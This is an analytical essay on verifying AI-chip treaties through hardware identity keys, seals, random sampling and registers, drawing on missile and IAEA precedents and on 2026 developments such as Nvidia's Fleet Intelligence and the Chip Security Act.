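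Designers usually turn the pattern into a key. A circuit corrects the few cells that changed and calculates the same secret number each time. The chip doesn't store the key while the power is off, so there is less for an attacker to find. The pattern is unclonable, at least in the sense that nobody is known to be able to manufacture it to order, but the key exists in the chip's circuits while it is running, and someone who obtained it could copy it like any other key.

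An inspector who receives a signature also can't tell whether the key came from random variation or the factory chose it and kept a copy. This hardly matters to an American buyer who trusts Nvidia. But if a treaty had Chinese inspectors checking American accelerators, or American inspectors checking Chinese ones, the inspected party might control or influence the factory. It could then build two dies with the same key and declare only one. Inspectors would need to examine sample chips to confirm that the circuit works as specified.

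Physical unclonable functions share a principle and some history with Sandia's tags. In 1983 Sandia's Don Bauder wrote a report on protecting currency against counterfeiting, and later writers on physical unclonable functions often cite it as a forerunner. In 2002 Ravikanth Pappu and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described small tokens of clear epoxy filled with glass spheres, which scattered laser light into a random pattern. The tokens seem closely related to particle tags. That same year, another MIT group described a version in ordinary silicon circuits.

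So the chip circuits use a similar idea to the random-pattern tags, but the similarity does not show that chip designers took anything from the START programme. An inspector can look at a particle tag without relying on the inspected party's electronics, but reads a physical unclonable function through circuits which that party owns and may have built.

### What current accelerators offer

Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs leave the factory with a secret key inside, and Nvidia certifies the matching public key. The company developed this mainly so that customers who rent a GPU in someone else's building can check that it is genuine and runs approved software. A treaty inspector would want the same proof, but the GPU's owner would have stronger reasons to cheat.

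In May 2026 NVIDIA (2026) released Fleet Intelligence, a free service that builds on these keys. Customers install a small program on their servers, and it sends measurements such as power use and temperature to NVIDIA's cloud. NVIDIA published the program's source code so that others can audit it. According to the trade site Converge Digest, the service also checks each GPU's software against NVIDIA's certificates.

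According to a summary on daily.dev, that check covers only two recent generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. If so, it leaves out the older H100 and H200.

The service estimates a GPU's location from network data and system configuration, according to Location Business News' *Nvidia Introduces Opt-In Software to Track and Manage AI GPU Fleets*. The board has no satellite navigation receiver. A later report, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), adds that the service also uses communication delays. In these accounts, Nvidia has not said how accurate the estimate is or how well it holds up against an owner who tries to falsify it. The measurements come from a program on the owner's computer, and only the signed answer from the die is hard for the owner to fake.

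The service was voluntary at first. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged it unlikely to work as an anti-smuggling control because operators could decline to take part. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for non-American "neoclouds", the newer companies that rent out AI computing power. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes the company's aim as helping "to combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion".

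The tool will verify the identity and location of GPUs for audits by the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*. Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery to see whether the equipment is still there. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not disclosed any penalties for customers who do not comply.

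The service covers more than 100,000 GPUs. For comparison, by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

A GPU that stops reporting may have been switched off, failed, or been shipped toward another country, and Nvidia cannot tell which. The IAEA faces the same problem when a camera stops providing images. A useful rule would set the number of days without a report after which someone visits or the maker asks for the board back. Without such a rule, the tool will mainly confirm the locations of GPUs whose owners have no reason to conceal them.

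### Extracted keys and tamper-evident chips

Researchers have repeatedly extracted secret keys from commercial processors that were supposed to protect them, so a registry based on keys has to allow for some of them leaking.

Scher and Thiergart consider private key extraction the main security problem for location checks, because someone who extracts a chip's key can spoof its location. They think current chips probably need better protection before states could rely on remote checks. Their alternative is for inspectors to visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras, which could begin at once. Host governments may object to giving inspectors this access, whereas a remote check would reveal only roughly where a chip is.

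They also describe FlexHEG, in which a separate secure processor works beside the accelerator inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. Similarly, some IAEA seals erase their keys when someone opens the housing. Scher and Thiergart thought one version of FlexHEG could be designed and tested in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips.

An enclosure that destroys an accelerator on a false alarm would be expensive, though. If it went off by mistake once in 1,000 accelerator-years, a data centre with 10,000 accelerators would lose ten a year, worth about $300,000 at $30,000 each. Erasing the key instead would be cheaper for the owner. The accelerator would still compute, but it would lose its identity and have to be enrolled again in front of inspectors.

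In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list security features built into chips as one of six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. They also see severe security challenges, including suppliers that the other side does not trust, and say insecure chips may have to be replaced. Tamper-proofing on the chip and tamper-proof enclosures for servers both need further research. Until that research makes substantial progress, they expect that determined states could get around the technical layers of verification. They consider methods that depend on people, such as whistleblower programmes and interviews, the most readily available.

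One of their research tasks addresses the untrusted factory. The aim is to let the inspecting party check whether a scan of a chip's physical layout matches the code that describes its design. If that worked at scale, a state could scan randomly chosen accelerators for hidden circuits, much as Fetter and Garwin wanted half of all tags dismantled.

Baker and colleagues limit their subject to thousands of AI chips working for several months, so errors in identifying individual chips matter less than they did for missiles. Ten extra missiles could matter under a low limit, but a host that copied ten keys and hid ten accelerators would gain very little towards a large training run. A treaty on computing at this scale could tolerate a few compromised keys, provided that compromising one did not make thousands of others easy to copy.

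### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress has been debating the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. It would require chip makers to track where advanced AI processors are and to tell the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*).

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within one year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country of any covered chip. A chip that is already abroad would therefore seem to come under the rule only when it moves again. The mechanism must, "to the maximum extent practicable", show reliably whether the chip has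 been illegally diverted, using techniques that are feasible on the day the law takes effect. The feasibility condition probably rules out the tamper-proof designs that Baker and colleagues consider to be still at the research stage.

The mechanism can be software, hardware or a physical measure. Options include audits or inventories at the buyer's site, company statements, and signals from the chip itself. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review considers signals the hardest option to evade, and that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, found in September that they were the cheapest.

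Rehman, who says she has no legal training, objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits when it should require random or short-notice ones. She is right that notice gives an owner time to rearrange things. The text also doesn't require auditors to verify a chip's identity by querying the die, so an inventory that read serial numbers from server labels would appear to qualify. Prosecutors say the labelled replicas were meant to pass this kind of check. The Commerce Department could fix this in its rules by requiring a signed response from each accelerator.

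Industry and Congress disagree about whether chips can report their location. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him otherwise in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this".

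Foster supports the bill and is recalling a conversation. He says that Nvidia never put anything in writing, and the company did not respond to questions about it. But less than three weeks after his account appeared, Nvidia made its own location tool compulsory for some customers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that tracking is infeasible. The association may still be right that nobody has tested such tracking against an owner who tries to defeat it.

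By December 2026 the Act had not become law. The Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), and lawmakers were circulating revised wording for the final text. House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass as high as 65 per cent, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

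The Act would help locate a diverted accelerator but would not stop it from working. Next year, Foster plans to propose a stricter rule requiring each advanced processor to have a licence and verify it before connecting. A smuggled accelerator that could not prove its identity would then be worth much less to the buyer.

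## Sealing, watching and sampling accelerators in data centres

A key inside the die can identify an accelerator, but a treaty would also need rules for every stage of the chip's life. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability, has drafted such rules in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). In the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China bans training runs above a certain size and enforces the ban by tracking chips. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared building that inspectors can enter. Any treaty that counts chips will need similar rules, so the draft is useful even to readers who doubt the need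 for such a ban.

### From the packaging plant to the rack

Suppose an accelerator, here called D-5, is going to a data centre with 100,000 others. It becomes a usable processor at the packaging plant, where machines join the die to its memory, so this is the natural place to enrol it. Inspectors there would have D-5 sign a random number, then record its public key beside the serial number on the package. The closest precedent is Votkinsk, where American monitors checked missiles as they left the factory. If an accelerator later turns up with an unknown key, somebody made it outside the monitored plants or kept it off the register. If two accelerators in different places have the same key, one of them is a counterfeit.

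Monitoring the gates of a chip packaging plant would achieve less than it did at the Votkinsk missile plant. The monitors at Votkinsk only had to check vehicles big enough to hold a missile, and the INF treaty kept them out of the plant itself. An accelerator fits in a pocket, so inspectors would have to work beside the production line and account for the dies, much as the IAEA accounts for uranium in a fuel factory. If 10,000 dies arrived and 9,200 packages left, the plant would have to show the inspectors 800 rejects.

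Scher and colleagues would start monitoring even earlier, at the factories that make the dies and the memory, and would stop any production that inspectors cannot follow. This is ambitious, but few sites would need monitoring. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the packaging of leading accelerators.

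From the plant, D-5 travels to a board maker, a server maker and perhaps a distributor. Under the draft treaty, the owner must announce each transfer 14 days ahead and wait for approval, and inspectors may watch. New START used similar notices to tie each missile's number to a declared location. For chips, inspectors could also seal the crate and, on arrival, have a random sample of the accelerators inside sign. A broken seal would reveal that the contents were swapped in transit, and the signatures would reveal a swap made before sealing. If American prosecutors are right about the servers diverted to China, the replicas that replaced them did not work, so they could not have signed.

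The IAEA's order of work applies at the data centre. The operator declares the inventory, and inspectors verify it before attaching seals. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, proposes a confidential hardware report modelled on the itemised lists that nuclear plants submit. It would cover chips, servers, memory, storage, network equipment and cooling. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now because it needs a central body with the power to demand it. Two states could also exchange such lists directly, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with missile data. Baker and colleagues would also adopt the IAEA's practice of checking a building against its drawings, in case a hidden room holds more chips. Verifying the inventory first would expose any dummy already in the rack, which the seals would otherwise protect.

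Accelerators that left the factory before the treaty are a harder case. The draft gives states 120 days to find and register them, with serial numbers "where available", and requires states to update the register every 90 days. START made a similar exception for older missiles, whose first-stage numbers the host did not have to declare. Inspectors can do better with chips that have a key, because from their first visit they can identify each chip by its key instead of the number on its label.

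### Checking 100,000 accelerators

If 1,000 of the 100,000 accelerators are substitutes, inspectors need about 300 random checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, by the same sampling formula as for missiles. If only 100 are substitutes, they need about 2,950. How much a loss matters depends on what the owner could do with the missing chips. Scher and colleagues calculated how long different numbers of H100s, at half their full speed, would take to reach the banned training size of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The table combines their times with the sample sizes.

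| Accelerators missing | Random checks for a 95 per cent chance of detection | Time the missing chips need to reach the banned size |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 12 days |
| 100 | 2,950 | 4 months |
| 16 | 17,100 | 2 years |

The largest diversions are the most dangerous, and although sampling can find them with the fewest checks, they also leave inspectors the least time. If inspectors come once a year, the owner of 1,000 diverted accelerators could finish the banned run months before the next visit. Sampling therefore needs to be combined with a measure that works between visits.

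A check has to show that a chip holds a signing key and that it is a working accelerator. The operator would take a tray of accelerators off the network, so that nobody could relay the inspectors' request to a chip elsewhere, and the inspectors would ask each die they had chosen to sign a number. They could then give each die a short calculation that a working accelerator finishes in a known time. An ordinary computer with a copied key could sign the number but would be far too slow at the calculation.

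If each check took a team 20 minutes, five teams would need about two and a half working days for 300 checks and five weeks for 2,950. During a five-week visit, the operator could move genuine accelerators ahead of the inspectors, so the visit would need a ban on moving hardware, like the stand-down in the Buddy Tag scheme.

It also matters which 300 accelerators the inspectors choose. The site has about 1,390 racks of 72 chips, and 1,000 substitutes would fill 14 of them. Inspectors who save time by checking all 288 chips in four racks would have a 4 per cent chance of picking one of those 14. If they check one accelerator in each of 300 randomly chosen racks, they have at least a 95 per cent chance of finding a substitute, whether the owner has concentrated the substitutes or scattered them.

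These checks use little of the owner's computing time. Taking 300 racks out of service for an hour loses 21,600 of the site's 876 million annual chip-hours, or 0.0025 per cent. The owner may still object, because a large training run can use thousands of chips in step, and removing one rack may interrupt all of them.

#### Seals and cameras

Sealing every rack would take about 1,390 seals. If each electronic seal cost $3,000, the total would be about $4 million, compared with some $3 billion for the accelerators. Securing the rack itself is a bigger problem than the cost, because inspectors have to trust the whole enclosure, and a rack has doors, removable panels, and openings for cables and cooling pipes.

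Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, that there are 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide. If all of them were in 72-chip racks, one seal per rack would mean about 280,000 seals, nearly 11 times the 26,000 that the IAEA verified in 2023. Many are in eight-chip servers instead. If all of them were, one seal per server would mean about 2.5 million seals, almost 100 times the IAEA's number. An inspectorate with about as many staff as the IAEA could not check all of these every year, so it would have to sample the seals too.

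Cameras need less attention from inspectors but work less well for chips than for spent fuel. Moving a fuel flask is slow, but a technician can pull out a tray in minutes, so a camera that takes a picture every ten minutes could miss the whole operation. Continuous video of the exits, together with a search of whatever leaves, would be more useful.

#### False alarms

The Defense Nuclear Agency wanted its missile tags to reject a genuine item less than once in a million readings. Even for ordinary computer parts, a false rejection rate of one in a thousand would be too high, because so many readings would be taken.

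| Checks in a year | False alarms at 1 in 1,000 | False alarms at 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 accelerators at one site | 0.3 | 0.0003 |
| All 100,000 at the site, once | 100 | 0.1 |
| All 20.2 million worldwide, once | 20,200 | 20 |
| All 20.2 million worldwide, every day | 7.4 million | 7,400 |

A signature from a working chip is practically never wrong by chance. False alarms would come from crashed servers, network faults, expired certificates and register entries that nobody updated after a repair. Most of these would disappear if the inspectorate queried the chip again an hour later, before accusing anyone. If each reading failed independently once in a thousand times, two in a row would fail once in a million. But a dead chip fails every time, so repeated queries cannot distinguish it from a stolen one, and someone has to check in person.

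### When an accelerator fails

Missiles rarely leave their canisters, but accelerators fail often. If one board in 20 fails each year, as in the earlier example, a site with 100,000 accelerators replaces 5,000 a year, or about 14 a day. On average, each of the 1,390 racks needs a new accelerator three or four times a year. The chance that none of the 72 accelerators in a rack fails during the year is 0.95^72, or about 2.5 per cent, so only about 35 racks would still have their original seals after 12 months. Even at a failure rate of one in 100, technicians would open about half of the racks within a year. These figures leave out failed cables, pumps and power supplies.

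Sealing smaller units would leave a larger share of the seals intact. Nvidia's 72-chip racks hold the accelerators in 18 trays of four. With a seal on each tray, about 81 per cent of the seals would last a year at the higher failure rate. But the site would need 25,000 seals, nearly as many as the IAEA verified worldwide in 2023.

A broken seal matters less here than on a cask of spent fuel, because inspectors can easily repeat the original measurement. Suppose D-5 fails. The operator reports the failure before anyone opens the rack, and an electronic seal records the time of opening. A technician replaces the board with an enrolled spare, D-9, from a locked store and closes the rack. All 72 accelerators then sign a new number. The register should now list 71 old keys and D-9's. If the technician used the repair to take a second board, its key is missing, and the operator has to explain why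 within the hour. The IAEA treats a torn seal on an accessible container the same way.

Under the IAEA's rule that operators may not both attach and remove seals, technicians could open the racks, but inspectors would have to close them. Fourteen closures a day at 20 minutes each would take less than five hours, so two resident inspectors could manage them. Scher and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant.

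#### The failed board

It is harder to control what happens to D-5 than what happens in the rack. If an owner who wanted accelerators for a secret site added 500 false failure reports to the 5,000 real ones, the data centre's failure rate would rise from 5 to 5.5 per cent. Inspectors could not treat that increase as suspicious, because the rate also depends on the accelerators' model, age and cooling.

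The draft treaty therefore treats a broken chip as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction. The owner gains nothing by reporting a failure, because the chip still counts as theirs. Scher and colleagues also forbid salvaging or reselling parts without permission, and they want authorities to watch the repair trade, which could otherwise collect "broken" chips for an unmonitored cluster. Governments might buy broken chips at a reduced price to make sure they are destroyed. These rules would be costly for honest repair shops, which save money by moving good parts to new boards.

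Even so, the owner could keep a working D-5 and hand over another dead board with D-5's label. The genuine chip would never have to sign anything in this contents swap, because nobody expects a dead chip to respond. The inspectors need a physical mark that survives the chip's failure, such as a random pattern across the seam between package and board, photographed at enrolment. Alternatively, the maker could open a sample of the returned packages and compare the dies with its factory records. If 500 of the year's 5,500 returns were false, examining about 33 at random would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Little would be lost by opening them, since most of the boards are scrap anyway.

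If a failed board takes 30 days to reach the point where inspectors certify its destruction, about 410 boards from this site are in transit at any moment. If all of them secretly worked and were connected to each other, it would take them about a month to reach the training size that the draft bans. A short deadline for returning failed boards therefore helps more than a more elaborate seal.

The notice period has a similar effect on spares. If the owner has to announce every transfer 14 days ahead, it needs about 190 spares on site to cover two weeks of failures. Inspectors have to include those spares in the sample because they are accelerators too.

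A secret site would also need spares. If 10,000 hidden accelerators fail at 5 per cent a year, about 7,700 are left after five years without replacements. To keep all 10,000 running, the owner has to obtain 500 more every year, most easily through false repairs or false retirements. Fetter and Garwin counted on a similar burden for secret missiles. This burden matters less for accelerators, because a hidden data centre may have finished its work long before it loses a quarter of its chips.

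### Retirement

AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years. With a service life of five years, the site would retire 20,000 accelerators a year, or about 80 every working day.

As with New START's missile debris, the owner could keep the real accelerator and show inspectors something else. But inspectors can check each working accelerator's key minutes before a machine crushes it, then delete that key from the list of valid ones. Nobody can then use the key to pass a later inspection, although a chip that escaped the crusher would still compute. Chips that no longer work have to go through the same physical comparison as failed boards. The draft requires a destruction certificate for each batch, with methods that the treaty's technical body approves.

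Accelerators sold second-hand remain on the register, because surplus chips also count as working. The new owner's name and address would have to be added within days, or the register would soon be no better than the maker's sales records.

### Chips that nobody declared

All these checks start from a list of accelerators. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory divide the problem into three tasks: preventing misuse of monitored chips, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that are hidden. They expect the third task to fail first.

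Their figures support this. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, but the data centres it had identified held only about 15 per cent of the total. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million. This estimate is rough, but a million chips would fill ten sites of the size in the example, and no random sample of declared racks would include any of those chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China alone.

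Larger hidden data centres are easier for outsiders to find. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. With 1,000 H100s, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or a hotel. A hundred H100s and their equipment fit in a 12-metre shipping container. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all of those below it, though there were only four. Intelligence agencies may do better, but an owner who is actively hiding a larger site can also defeat the software.

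*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* recounts a similar history at the IAEA, whose older safeguards concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq's secret programme then led governments to strengthen the system. Nuclear inspectors can sometimes find traces of enrichment in the environment, but data centres leave no comparable particles.

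Scher and Thiergart conclude that a treaty should track chips from the factory and rely less on searching for secret buildings. This works for new chips, but for old ones the parties have to wait until the chips wear out or depend on sales records, informers and intelligence.

### Inspectors or instruments

Scher and Thiergart would begin by physically inspecting a random sample of chips, which they consider feasible now. They would add guarded exits if visits were too infrequent to catch a theft. They estimate that a register of chips would take less than a year to develop, and that secure location checks built into chips would take at least two years.

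In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recommend relying mainly on continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud services, with inspections when something looks wrong. Certain anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government would have to accuse a powerful ally. At a research event in April 2026, they examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties, using a database at Uppsala University. They found that international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly.

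The 12-day figure supports their case, because no inspectorate can visit every large site twice a month. But the IAEA owns its remote instruments and uses them to watch material that inspectors have already measured. For accelerators, much of the remote data would come from the chip owner's network, and no initial inventory exists yet. Automatic triggers also depend on low error rates. If one query in a thousand gave a false alarm, querying every chip once a year would send inspectors to 20,200 accelerators needlessly. It makes more sense to start with inspectors and shift the work to instruments as the instruments prove reliable.

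Baker and colleagues want several layers of verification because each can fail. They would check the custody of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction, and exempt people who own only a few. Pooling the checks worldwide would reduce the number needed. If 10,000 of the world's 20.2 million accelerators were substitutes, about 6,050 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But the United States and China would each want assurance about the other in particular, so each would insist on a large enough sample from the other's chips alone. Staff interviews and whistleblowers could also expose a swap, because replacing 1,000 accelerators takes technicians, drivers and someone to edit the repair log, and any of them might talk.

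Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, are more sceptical about access. They scored the strictness of verification in 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100, using weights they chose themselves. The three highest scores went to treaties between two states of similar power: START (58.69), New START (56.84) and INF (53.74). Wan and colleagues expect AI rules to rely mostly on reports and agreed triggers, since deep access to systems and training data is harder to carry out and to justify. Having 300 chips sign a number requires no such access and is closer to reading the number on a missile, which both superpowers accepted.

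### Where the comparison with missiles strains

Unlike missiles, which belong to governments, most accelerators belong to companies. Treaties have covered private firms before. The IAEA, for example, inspects privately owned nuclear plants. Scher and colleagues would let companies keep their chips, though small clusters might have to move to a larger monitored site, where their owners would use them remotely. If the American government seized chips for this purpose, the constitution would require it to compensate the owners. One data centre can also involve a landlord, a firm that owns the servers and a customer who rents them, so the treaty has to specify which of them lets inspectors in. Koopmanschap and Barten set these legal and commercial obstacles aside, so their confidence about monitored chips applies only to the technology.

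Trade secrets are easier to protect during an identity check than during any inspection of what the chips compute, because inspectors see racks and signatures but not customers' data or AI models. The register is sensitive because it shows how much computing power each company has, so it would have to be confidential, like declarations to the IAEA. Military and intelligence data centres are harder to handle. The draft treaty allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors there, which may be the only way to get it signed but also makes those sites an obvious place for a state to cheat.

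A missile's location matters because it threatens someone only where it can be launched, but an accelerator can do forbidden work without moving. Its owner can rent it to a customer on another continent while the seal stays intact, the camera shows an undisturbed rack and the die signs every number correctly. No tag would detect this, however hard it is to copy. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors to monitor what the chips are doing and, where that is impossible, to see that the chips are switched off.

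Seals could still help if inspectors put them on the cables. Chips training a large model together must exchange far more data than chips answering users' questions. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside, which would allow ordinary use but make a large training run across many groups inefficient. Inspectors could check and seal those few slow connections more easily than they could examine every program. This approach depends on current training methods, and researchers are already working on ways to train with less communication.

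Watching the chips' work also requires equipment that both sides trust. The owner may fear that a foreign sensor could be used to spy on it, and the inspectors may fear that the owner has altered the sensor. Baker and colleagues propose simple, published designs that both sides have examined, random samples that the owner takes apart, and enclosures that show tampering, some of which inspectors open on each visit. Fetter and Garwin suggested largely the same arrangement for missile tags. But a tag programme needed a few thousand devices, while one sensor per accelerator would mean millions. One sensor per rack would cut the number to hundreds of thousands but would make the measurements less exact.

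Simple power meters would not replace these measures. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts, and removing 1,000 would lower that by 1 per cent. Normal changes in the workload would hide the difference, and a cheater could put electric heaters in the empty places.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also worry about staffing. They estimate that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million. This gap is a serious problem if inspectors must judge whether a program breaks the rules. But technicians can count trays, read seals and follow a repair log, and an inspectorate could hire them at ordinary wages.

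Finally, the hardware changes much faster than a missile force. With 5,000 repairs and 20,000 retirements a year, a quarter of the site's register is new every 12 months, and each new entry is another chance to make a mistake or hide a theft. But turnover also removes the treaty's weakest records, which are those entered on the owner's word alone. If owners replace a fifth of their accelerators each year with ones that inspectors enrolled at the packaging plant, the chips in those records will be gone in about five years.
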